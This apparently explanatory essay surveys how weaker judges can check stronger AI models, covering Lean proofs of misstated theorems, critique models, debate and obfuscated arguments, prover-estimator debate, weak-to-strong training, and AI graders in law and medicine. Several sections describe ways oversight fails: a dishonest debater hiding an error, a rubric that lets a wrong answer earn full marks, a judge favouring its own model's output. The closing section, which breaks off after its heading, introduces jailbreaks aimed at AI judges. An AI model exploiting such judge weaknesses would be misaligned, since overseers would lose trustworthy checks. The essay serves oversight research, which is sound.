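Tests can miss errors in code. Suppose a model writes a function that calls a year a leap year if it is divisible by 4. The function passes tests for 2023, 2024 and 2028 but fails for 2100, which is not a leap year. A formal proof can cover every input, but only for the behaviour that someone has specified. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a case in which an Anthropic engineer had Claude Opus 5.5 describe one of the company's software packages in a formal language, which led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing errors. They call this good news but note that it doesn't show the code is correct.

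Kumar and colleagues found that judges do much better on factual claims when they can see the source. Long reports are harder to judge because the judge has to notice what is missing. A report on a company for sale may contain 200 correct figures and omit the lawsuit that should stop the purchase. Pension advice to a 35-year-old is also hard to judge, because the result isn't known for three decades, and even then a bad plan may have turned out well through luck.

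How hard an answer is to check can depend more on its form than on its subject. In this respect, a mathematical proof in ordinary prose is closer to a professional report than to a formal proof. When OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions*, it warned that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

### What the proof checker Lean certifies

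Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry", but Lean can list all such gaps and any extra axioms. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. It holds, roughly, that waves cannot stay in extreme focus for long. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019, and the new proof covers every dimension. According to InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026), the models produced the proof on 18 October and OpenAI had a Lean version the next day.

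On 24 November, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns walks along the edges of many-sided shapes. On a cube, the walk from one corner to the opposite one takes three edges. Hirsch asked whether walking between two corners of a shape with n flat sides in d dimensions ever requires more than n − d edges, which for the cube is 6 − 3 = 3. In 2010, Francisco Santos found a shape that requires slightly more. The polynomial version allowed much longer walks, provided some polynomial in n and d limited their length. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, recalls a public collaboration that began in 2010 and failed to settle this version.

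In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts accepted the disproof because it had a Lean certificate, without looking at the disproof itself. Huiberts works on this kind of problem and could presumably have studied the proof, but nobody could inspect the counterexample the way they can inspect Alpöge's map. The smallest shape in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions, according to an AI model Huiberts consulted.

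A developer can therefore let a model try to prove a fixed statement any number of times and get a verdict on each attempt without a human label. Here step 2 is false, and so is the assumption that only people can supply what the judge lacks. The check still has practical limits. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, mentions a past bug in the kernel and warns that there may be others. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, and the blogger could run the check only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

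In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects that believing a result because Lean accepted it is still an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows a result until he has studied the proof. This may be a good reason for mathematicians to keep reading proofs, but a training run only requires Lean's verdict to be correct.

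### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean cannot certify that a formal statement says what its author meant. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrated this with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. For 20, the primes could be 7 and 13. A simplified version of the trick works like this:

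1. The intended statement is that for every even number N from 6 upwards, there are primes p and q with p + q = N.
2. The formal statement asks instead for primes with (p + q) − N = 0. In ordinary arithmetic this means the same thing.
3. Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, so a subtraction that would go below zero gives zero. In Lean, 6 − 20 = 0.
4. The proof chooses p = 3 and q = 3 every time. Since N is at least 6, (3 + 3) − N is always 0.

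Every step of the proof is valid, but the theorem has no bearing on Goldbach's conjecture. Karazoupis's version passed all six kernel checks that he ran. When he tested the pair (3, 3) on 999,998 even numbers in exact arithmetic, its sum matched the target only for 6.

Some misstatements of a theorem come to light because they can't be proved. The Xena post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false, and no proof of it will pass. The dangerous mistakes are those that make a statement easier to prove, because a proof of the wrong claim can then pass.

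A Lean file can also be correct but prove less than the paper it accompanies. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Xena counts about 38 in which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. In December, OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture came with a Lean proof that one counterexample exists. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the accompanying papers also claim infinitely many, which the Lean proof does not cover. One of the papers gets its counterexamples from a different argument, which uses methods Kim Morrison helped develop. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, is excited by that argument but jokes that it may be "nonsense" until it too has a Lean proof.

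Reading the formal statement can be a large job. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture needed more than 10,000 lines of new definitions just to state the problem. For the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that an AI system has proved in Lean, the crucial definitions take up about 5,600 lines. Xena reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones. It argues that by far the best evidence that the definitions are correct is that the proof succeeded, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

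Lean's acceptance of a theorem also doesn't show that a written proof of it is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and that product is −1. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors. If a developer had rewarded the written proof because Lean accepted the translation, they would have rewarded a faulty proof.

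Comparing a statement with its meaning doesn't necessarily require a person. Bastounis and colleagues also used GPT-6 to compare OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations with its Lean code. In under four minutes, it found that an estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives while the one in the code needs five, although the researchers had told it which lemma to examine. A model could also test the Goldbach statement on 20 and find the problem. But someone still has to decide what the theorem was supposed to say, and in a less formal field that decision may take most of the effort.

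People make mistakes in written proofs too. In *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, Tan (2026) translated a paper by three mathematicians into Lean without AI help and found many errors and omissions. So an expert's approval of a prose proof is an imperfect ground truth, and a judge that disagrees with the expert may be right.

### Sandwiching and critique models

Where no mechanical check exists, researchers have tried to give a weaker judge enough help to assess a stronger model. They often test this by "sandwiching", a term that Ajeya Cotra introduced in 2021. They choose a task on which a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get good answers using the model and some method of supervision, without help from the experts. Afterwards, the researchers compare the non-experts' answers with the experts'. In a 2022 experiment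 by Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic, people who could chat with an unreliable model answered exam and reading questions better than either the people or the model alone.

A method that passes this test could replace expert labels during training, but the test itself requires experts. It also provides little direct evidence about tasks on which the model outperforms every expert, because no one can supply the answers to compare against.

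An AI can help a person check an answer by critiquing it, because a specific complaint can be easier to check than the whole answer. If a critic says that the leap-year function fails for 2100, a person can run it and see. Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to write such critiques (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code and described them, which gave the researchers known errors to train and test the model on. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The model also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code.

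But the critics also reported bugs that weren't there. Contractors who worked with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. So in 2024 people still improved AI criticism of code, mainly by rejecting false complaints. Those critics are several generations old, and the 16 fixes that came from formalising Anthropic's software suggest that current models are much better at finding bugs. The fixes don't show how many of the current models' complaints are false.

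### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. The judge may have to settle only one narrow point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a dispute over a large change to a program, where the answer depends on which version of a library the company runs. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The debaters argued for three rounds and could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. The paper compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer while the judge asks questions. The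 assigned answer was wrong half the time.

| What the judge had | AI judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | 89% or more |

Debate closed a little over 60% of the gap between the AI judge's accuracy when it knew only the question and its accuracy when it had the whole story, while consultancy closed 13%. Selecting arguments for persuasiveness made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies, where a persuasive model misleads a judge more easily because no opponent can reply.

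However, the judges could have understood the story if they had read it, and the quotation tool gave them reliable pieces of it. A non-expert judging a tax argument may have every document and still not follow the argument. Kenton, Goodman and Shah (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the test to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task. It also beat letting the judge answer unaided on reading questions where the judge lacked the text, but the results of that comparison were mixed where the judge had the same information as the debaters. These mixed results are probably more relevant to specialised work.

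*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy is closer than debate to ordinary chatbot use, because one model offers an answer and a person decides whether to accept it. But a chatbot isn't usually assigned a wrong answer to defend. When Kenton and colleagues let the models choose their own answers, judges still accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy.

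More recent work suggests that the type of judge matters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before a debate, to separate what the debate taught them from what they already thought. As the title states, people corrected their judgements and the weaker models didn't. This fits the 2024 results, in which human judges did better than AI judges under every method. This evidence favours using people to judge debates, at least when the alternative is a weak model.

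### Training a strong model on weak labels

A weak judge's labels may also be good enough without any help, if the model that learns from them already has most of the relevant knowledge. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

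(strong model on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model on correct labels − weak model)

Suppose the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the weak model's labels. Training on the weak model's labels then recovers 15 of the 30 percentage points between the weak model's score and the strong model's best score, or half the gap.

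On standard language tasks, the strong models typically recovered about half of the gap. Adding a training term that let the strong model keep its own confident predictions when they contradicted the labels raised the share to nearly 80% where the two models differed most. Without such additions, the strong models recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which chatbot answer people prefer. This result is discouraging because that task is the closest to AI feedback, although the models tested date from 2023.

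A strong model can outperform its weak teacher if the teacher's mistakes are hard to learn and the right pattern is easy to learn. Random errors do less damage to a reward model than systematic ones for the same reason. Burns and colleagues warned that human errors may be easier for strong models to imitate than a small model's errors, because strong models' training data contain so much human writing. Developers would need some correct labels to find out whether a model had learned such errors.

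### Obfuscated arguments

Debate has a weakness that more capable debaters may not overcome. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics questions, with human judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could find the mistake.

RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has published, illustrates the problem. An honest debater can show that it has prime factors with a test that detects composite numbers without factoring them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two subclaims, that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one subclaim must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. If the judge picks one and asks for more detail, the dishonest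 debater divides the range again.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge in practice, because the two arguments look so different. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart, since an honest argument can also be long and depend on every step. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the error. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for errors or would still hold despite a few mistakes.

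Debate can replace expertise only to a limited extent. Barnes and Christiano argue that experts can justifiably be confident of far more than they can prove to a layperson step by step. A doctor may recognise an illness from having seen hundreds of cases. In a debate, the doctor would have to justify the diagnosis with a long chain of explicit claims, and an opponent could cast doubt on the chain without finding a mistake in it.

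### Prover-estimator debate and its assumptions

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a debate in which the honest side no longer has to find the mistake. One model, the prover, gives an answer and divides the argument for it into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim to pursue and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The prover gains points if the next round shows it was right. In the final round, a human judgement replaces the estimator's probability.

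Suppose a dishonest prover divides the numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and makes a subclaim for each, that it contains no prime factor. The smaller of the two primes must lie in one of them. The estimator can reply that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true, but that exactly one is false, so the conclusion is certainly false. If neither model can tell which range contains the factor, the prover can't gain much by challenging any of the probabilities. It will usually pick a true subclaim, for which the estimate is off by only a tenth. If it then divides that range into ten, the estimate for each smaller range will be off by about a hundredth.

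The main theorem has two parts. A dishonest prover cannot do well on average against an estimator with somewhat more computing power. An honest prover can always secure a positive score, but only under two conditions:

- **Provability.** The prover must be able to answer every subquestion in its own argument. The doctor who recognises an illness from experience may fail this condition.
- **Stability.** Small doubts about the subclaims must not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most ρ × ε, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is.

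Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the supportive studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. In a chain of ten steps that must all be right, one error is enough to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 10.

The computation needed to judge a fragile argument grows quickly. With d levels of subclaims, the honest prover's guaranteed score is 1/ρ^(d+1). With three levels, that score is 1/256 for the drug example and 1/10,000 for the chain. The estimator has to keep a dishonest prover's score below this, and the bound on the estimator's computation grows with the inverse square of the allowed error. The bound also includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims per round, which is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten.

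When an argument is too fragile, the protocol rejects it even if it is correct. This protects the judge from error but provides no useful training signal on questions that need such arguments. A long mathematical proof is fragile, but Lean can check every step. A business plan that depends on eight things going right is also fragile, and no program can check it.

These results are mathematical and don't show that real models would learn to debate honestly. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem's definition of stability. The theorem also treats the human judgement in the final round as correct. But in a debate about a drug dose, the last subclaim might be that a patient's kidneys can clear the drug safely, which a judge without medical training could not settle.

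## Medicine, law and other specialised work

No program can check a diagnosis or a court ruling the way Lean checks a proof, so in most professions researchers test an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with those of practitioners. The results vary widely. On a Polish legal exam, an AI judge gave high marks to work that the examiners failed, while on several medical tests AI judges agree with doctors about as well as doctors agree with one another. Part of the difference comes from the task, since some AI judges only had to look for points that an expert had written down, while others had to decide what mattered.

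### Four causes of difficulty

A field can be hard for an AI judge because the model was trained on little text about it, practitioners learn it by doing, results come late or never, or experts disagree. A stronger model would help with the lack of text and perhaps with practical knowledge, but it can do little about late or missing results or disagreement among experts.

Models have probably been trained on relatively little text about Polish public contract law. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the exam for membership of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The strongest, GPT-4.1, answered 72% of the 50 multiple-choice questions correctly without search and 84% when a simple search supplied provisions from the statutes. With a more elaborate search that also returned past rulings, it scored only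 74%. The examiners thought that a person with access to every provision would have scored perfectly. Stronger models will have been trained on more text and should make better use of search results, so gaps in training text should matter less with time. But a model cannot learn from text it is never given, such as a hospital's internal protocols.

Other knowledge comes from practice. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked clinical psychologists to compare pairs of answers to questions about mental health. One psychologist preferred a short answer because the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder and worry needlessly over a longer one. Textbooks describe the disorder, but clinicians learn how a patient is likely to take advice largely by seeing patients. The AI judge in the study often treated more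 detail as greater clarity. A stronger model may pick up some of this knowledge, since practitioners write about their work, but it is hard to know how much because tests tend to leave such work out. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work, excluded tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, which people use but can't fully put into words.

Szymanski and colleagues also asked dietitians which of two answers taught an approach that a client could apply for "long-term success". There was no client to follow, so the dietitians and the judge were both forecasting, and if they disagreed, the study could not show which was right. A stronger model would also have to forecast. It might do so more accurately where someone has recorded how earlier clients fared, but the improvement would come from those records.

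Experts can also disagree about what a good answer is. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) used data from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians write short, tricky patient cases and compare two models' answers. When two clinicians compared the same pair of answers, their agreement was low, with a kappa of only 0.22. No judge can agree with both clinicians when they disagree with each other. A stronger model might predict the majority view better, but someone would still have to decide to treat that view as the standard.

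### The Polish appeal exam

In the written part of the Polish exam, candidates have two hours to draft a judgment on a set of facts. In the 2025 case, a public buyer had rejected a bidder's offer because a document was incomplete. According to the answer key, candidates should uphold the bidder's appeal, because the buyer should have asked the bidder to complete the document. To pass, candidates need 50 points out of 100 and must make no fundamental errors.

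The official committee marked judgments written by GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model, and failed all three. Karp and colleagues then had GPT-4o mark the same judgments, using the committee's criteria and the answer key.

| Author of the judgment | Total: committee | Total: GPT-4o | Legal provisions (of 30): committee | Legal provisions: GPT-4o | Facts (of 30): committee | Facts: GPT-4o |
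|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 | 5 | 27 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 | 8 | 27 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 | 4 | 25 |

The largest gap was on the use of legal provisions, where the committee gave every judgment zero and GPT-4o gave every judgment 28 points. The committee found these faults:

- Claude's judgment cited articles that do not exist and misread the rule on completing documents.
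- GPT-4.1 raised a legal problem that was not in the case and supported it with unrelated rulings.
- Bielik confused the rule on completing documents with the question of whether the offer met the buyer's requirements. It also dated its judgment before the appeal.
- All three got the costs wrong.

The mistakes over costs are the most revealing, because the answer key listed the correct total, 18,760 złoty, and who should pay it. In the finance experiment described earlier, giving a judge an expert's reference answer fixed most of its errors. Here the judge had the official answers and still gave marks that were far too high, so missing information can't fully explain its errors.

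A more likely explanation is that the criteria were too broad. For legal provisions, GPT-4o had to award up to 30 points for choosing, interpreting and applying the right law. Grading that properly takes nearly as much legal knowledge as writing the judgment, and an answer key can't list every article that a candidate might invent. GPT-4o did much better on narrow questions. When Karp and colleagues used it to extract facts from 101 cases, such as the date of the appeal and whether the buyer had told other bidders about it, its answers were correct about 97% of the time.

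The study covers only three pieces of work and one judge, a model from 2024. The committee also knew that AI systems had written the judgments, because the law prevented the researchers from mixing them with the real candidates' work. This may have made the committee harsher. But general harshness towards AI would not explain why the committee scored GPT-4.1 and Bielik 29 points apart while GPT-4o scored them only 3 apart. A judge that gives nearly the same mark to a weak judgment and a much worse one is of little use for training, even if someone corrects for its generosity.

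The judgments also impressed the committee at first. Its members said the texts looked formally correct and well written until read closely. An expert who marks quickly could make the same mistake as GPT-4o, so the value of expert marks depends on how much time the experts have.

### Dietitians and psychologists

Szymanski and colleagues found a smaller gap. They wrote 25 questions on dietetics and 25 on mental health, and had GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo answer them. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each question in their field. GPT-4 did the same task as the AI judge, and ten lay people per field did it later.

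| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Judge and lay people | 80% | 80% |

Szymanski and colleagues conclude that experts should stay involved in evaluation. The numbers support this only weakly, because there were so few questions. The judge's figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that each of the 25 questions counted once. If so, telling the judge to act as an expert improved the result by one question in each field. The margin of error on the 64% is about 19 percentage points, more than the gap between the judge and the experts.

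The judge's closer agreement with lay people is uncertain for the same reason. Szymanski and colleagues suggest it comes from training, because lay people provide most preference labels. They report that a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The gap is too small to produce that result with 25 questions per field, so the test presumably counted every person's rating separately, although ratings of the same question are not independent.

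The experts' written reasons are better evidence of what the judge missed. One dietitian objected to a false claim about carbohydrates, and another to advice that would not help someone with diabetes. A psychologist called one answer harmful because it gave the user a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. The judge overlooked problems like these and often repeated points from the question or the answers. Like the experts, it preferred answers that referred the user to a professional, but a referral is easy to spot without the subject knowledge needed to recognise the false claim about carbohydrates.

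### HealthBench

In OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), physicians write the grading criteria and a model applies them. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar Chinese test, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the replies to 5,000 health conversations. A criterion for a question about chest pain might give points for telling the user to call an ambulance and deduct points for suggesting that they wait until morning. GPT-4.1 judges whether a reply meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points. The judge can apply the chest pain criterion without recognising that chest pain can be an emergency, because it only has to check whether the reply tells the user to call an ambulance.

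OpenAI tested the judge by comparing its decisions with physicians' on whether replies met 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. The measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". It runs from 0 to 1, and a judge that marked everything as met would score at most 0.5. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, which *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) describes as close to the agreement between physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the medical answers in Google's search results, repeated the test on 3,000 replies in October 2026 and got nearly the same score, 0.707.

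Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues ran the test with Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model from 2026 that anyone can download, and it scored 0.698. Physicians scored 0.672 when each was compared with the other physicians who had graded the same reply. On these criteria, the model agreed with physicians at least as well as another physician did.

However, the physicians' grades cover only the 34 shared criteria, and most HealthBench criteria are each written for one conversation. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, 15% of the 41,180 criteria the judge applied were shared. Judges can differ a great deal on the rest. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had two models grade the same replies to the full set of conversations, Gemma gave them 59.9% and Qwen3-30B gave them 69.3%. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, the scores were 34.4% and 50.2%. At least one of these judges must differ substantially from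 physicians, but the published grades aren't enough to tell which.

Grading against a list of criteria also tends to reward long answers, because they have more chances to include each point. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues correct for this by deducting 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. With this correction, one of their models gained 4.6 points from medical training instead of 10.0. The psychologist who worried about overwhelming a patient would have marked some long answers down, but a judge that works from a list will do so only if the list includes length.

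### GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which take a person about seven hours on average. Other professionals then compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour. OpenAI also built an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons for 220 of the tasks.

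A verdict counts as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if it prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. If H is a professional's verdict and A is the automated grader's, their agreement is

agreement = 1 − |H − A|

averaged over all the comparisons. Opposite verdicts score 0, and a tie against a preference scores 0.5. The automated grader agreed with professionals 65.7% of the time by this measure, and professionals agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. Both figures are lower than they look, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%.

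The 65.7% figure excludes 12 tasks that the grader could not assess reliably, for example because they needed internet access. Agreement was lower on the work of OpenAI's more capable models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to evidence that models often favour their own output. This is a problem for developers, who usually want to test their newest model. OpenAI offers the grader as a cheaper alternative to professionals but says it doesn't fully replace them.

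### Agreement among experts as a yardstick

Apart from the Polish exam study, which had only a single committee's marks, the studies above compare a judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another. The comparison is fairer than expecting 100%, but it is easy to misread. Suppose that one of two answers really is better, that each expert picks it 80% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. Two experts then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

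0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

If experts are right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a judge with the same accuracy and independent errors will agree with an expert 68% of the time, and a judge that is always right will agree 80% of the time. So a judge that agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other is about as accurate as one typical expert, and a more accurate judge could agree with them more often.

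The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how far the GDPval grader was behind the professionals. Assuming no ties, professionals who agreed with each other 70.8% of the time would each have been right about 82% of the time, and the automated grader about 74% of the time. The five-point gap in agreement therefore corresponds to a gap of about eight points in accuracy. If the professionals share some mistakes, their agreement overstates how often they are right.

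The table below collects the results and adds MedHELM, a set of 121 medical tasks. *EvidenceAgentBench* reports that a panel of models agreed with clinicians on these tasks slightly better than clinicians agreed with one another, as measured by intraclass correlation, which shows how closely numerical ratings match.

| Test and judge | Measure | Judge with experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
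| Dietetics, GPT-4 | Agreement rate | 64% | 75% |
| Mental health, GPT-4 | Agreement rate | 60% | 72% |
| GDPval, GPT-5 grader | Agreement, with half credit for ties | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| MedHELM, panel of models | Intraclass correlation | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| HealthBench, Gemma 4 31B | Macro-F1 | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| MOOVE, Gemma 4 31B | Kappa with the other clinicians' most common verdict | 0.36 | 0.31 |

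Judges trail the experts in the first three tests and match or slightly exceed them in the medical tests below. The measures and questions differ, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. In the MOOVE test, the judge did about as well as a clinician even though it had no criteria written for the particular case. It had to decide which answer a clinician would prefer overall, as GPT-4 did in the study of dietitians and psychologists.

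An average like this can hide the errors that matter most. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also compared verdicts on five separate qualities for the 576 of 1,325 MOOVE pairs on which every clinician had preferred the same answer or called it a tie. The paper describes Gemma's agreement with clinicians on safety (kappa 0.31) as close to the agreement between clinicians (also 0.31). But Gemma's figure covers only the pairs on which the clinicians agreed about safety. Gemma's kappa is 0.20 when its verdicts are compared with each clinician's own. By the same method, Gemma trails the clinicians on whether an answer suits the clinical setting (0.49 against 0.62), which is the kind of thing clinicians learn to judge in practice. Gemma and the clinicians are within about 0.03 of each other on the remaining qualities.

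A more capable model is not always a better judge of these cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol matched the clinicians' verdict on 65.5% of the 576 pairs, while Gemma matched it on 76.6%. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning for every judge, which may have hurt GPT-5.6 more than Gemma. GPT-5.6 may also have detected faults that the clinicians missed. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because its only standard is the clinicians' verdict.

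Some newer projects have no expert grades to check their AI judges against. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, built a coach for dental hygiene students and compared five AI judges with one another, because expert graders are slow and expensive. The comparison exposed some faults, such as one judge reporting made-up content that no other judge found. But they point out that judges can agree and all be wrong, and that only independent expert grading, which they have not yet done, can show whether the scores are any good.

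### Applying criteria and writing them

The evidence mostly suggests that models are better at applying narrow criteria than at coming up with their own. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues provide a small example with Gemma. It matched physicians when it applied their criteria in HealthBench, but when Gemma and Gemini 3.6 Flash checked medical training data for mistakes without such criteria, they found only 3 of 6 factual errors and 1 of 4 made-up statements. Ten errors are too few to prove much, but the result is consistent with the larger studies.

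Narrow criteria are easier to apply than broad ones. *RubricsTree* (2026), a method for grading AI health assistants, breaks its criteria into yes-or-no questions. Its verdicts agreed with those of six clinical experts with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.43 for an existing method that gives overall scores, though the two methods may differ in other ways too. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) changed only the grading scale for a model that marked answers to school science questions using a reference answer and a rubric. The model's kappa with the expert grades was 0.51 when it had two categories, correct and incorrect, and 0.34 when it had five. It often gave partial credit to irrelevant answers. The Polish exam's 30-point criterion for legal provisions is an extreme case of the same problem.

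Models judge answers less accurately when they have to write the criteria themselves. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, describes a test on 1,147 difficult pairs of answers. Replacing the models' own rubrics with human ones improved the judges' accuracy by 27% on average, and giving the models more computation did not close the gap. A poor rubric can also be worse than none. In another test that the survey cites, GPT-4o chose the better answer 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% of the time with a simple model-written one.

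These comparisons probably favour the human rubrics somewhat. If people also decided which answer was better, their rubrics and verdicts reflect the same standards, and a model's rubric could be reasonable but differ from those standards. But this doesn't explain why GPT-4o did worse with a model's rubric than with no rubric.

When models write rubrics, they mostly go wrong in choosing which criteria to include. *RubricBench* (2026) found that the best method recovered 53.8% of the criteria that people had written, and it started from general criteria that people had supplied. In one example, the task was impossible as stated. The human rubric checked whether the answer noticed this, while the model's rubric only checked for particular tools, so the worse answer won. *RubricArmor* (2026) shows that in training, a wrong answer can get full marks if the rubric leaves out an essential fact or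 describes it too vaguely.

Medical rubrics written by models have the same weakness. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models captured the general aim of physicians' rubrics but not the specific clinical points. The models did better when they saw human rubrics for similar questions, and better still after training on human rubrics. This suggests that experts could save time by writing a first set of criteria and using it to help a model write others.

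Developers are trying to do without that first set. *Rubricon* (2026) has a model draft five rubrics for a task and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then looks for bad answers that still satisfy the rubric and adds criteria to catch them. References from experts are optional. The method should remove criteria that any evasive answer could meet. But it treats the strong model's answers as better, so it has little chance of catching an error that both models make. If each model fails to identify a treatment as dangerous for a patient with kidney disease, the rubric is unlikely to include a criterion about it.

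An expert can often supply such a point in a few words. Before Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues generated their training data, four clinicians reviewed the instructions for the model that would write it. They narrowed an instruction to avoid "outdated" treatments, because an older treatment may be the right one where resources are scarce, and removed wording that assumed an American setting. The model then used the corrected instructions to write thousands of examples.

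Written criteria pass on practical knowledge, as the clinicians' correction did, and can make up for missing text. *ClinConsensus* has 30 criteria for each of 2,500 cases from Chinese practice, because HealthBench does not cover Chinese guidelines. But criteria don't resolve disagreement among experts, since whoever writes them decides which view counts. *EvidenceAgentBench* tries to avoid depending on one physician's view by basing its reference answers on systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies and so bring in the outcomes of earlier patients. Its criteria are so far one author's drafts, which physicians are still reviewing.

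## AI judges facing adversarial inputs

Some AI judges face people who are trying to fool them, which nobody was doing in the medical and legal tests. A company may use an AI judge to block harmful answers, and some users will look for ways past it. Researchers also use AI judges to measure how often jailbreaks (inputs designed to get a model past its safeguards) succeed, and the inventors of a new jailbreak benefit from a high success rate. In these settings, it matters how easily someone can find the judge's errors, which its average accuracy on ordinary cases may not show.

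### Average error and searched-for error

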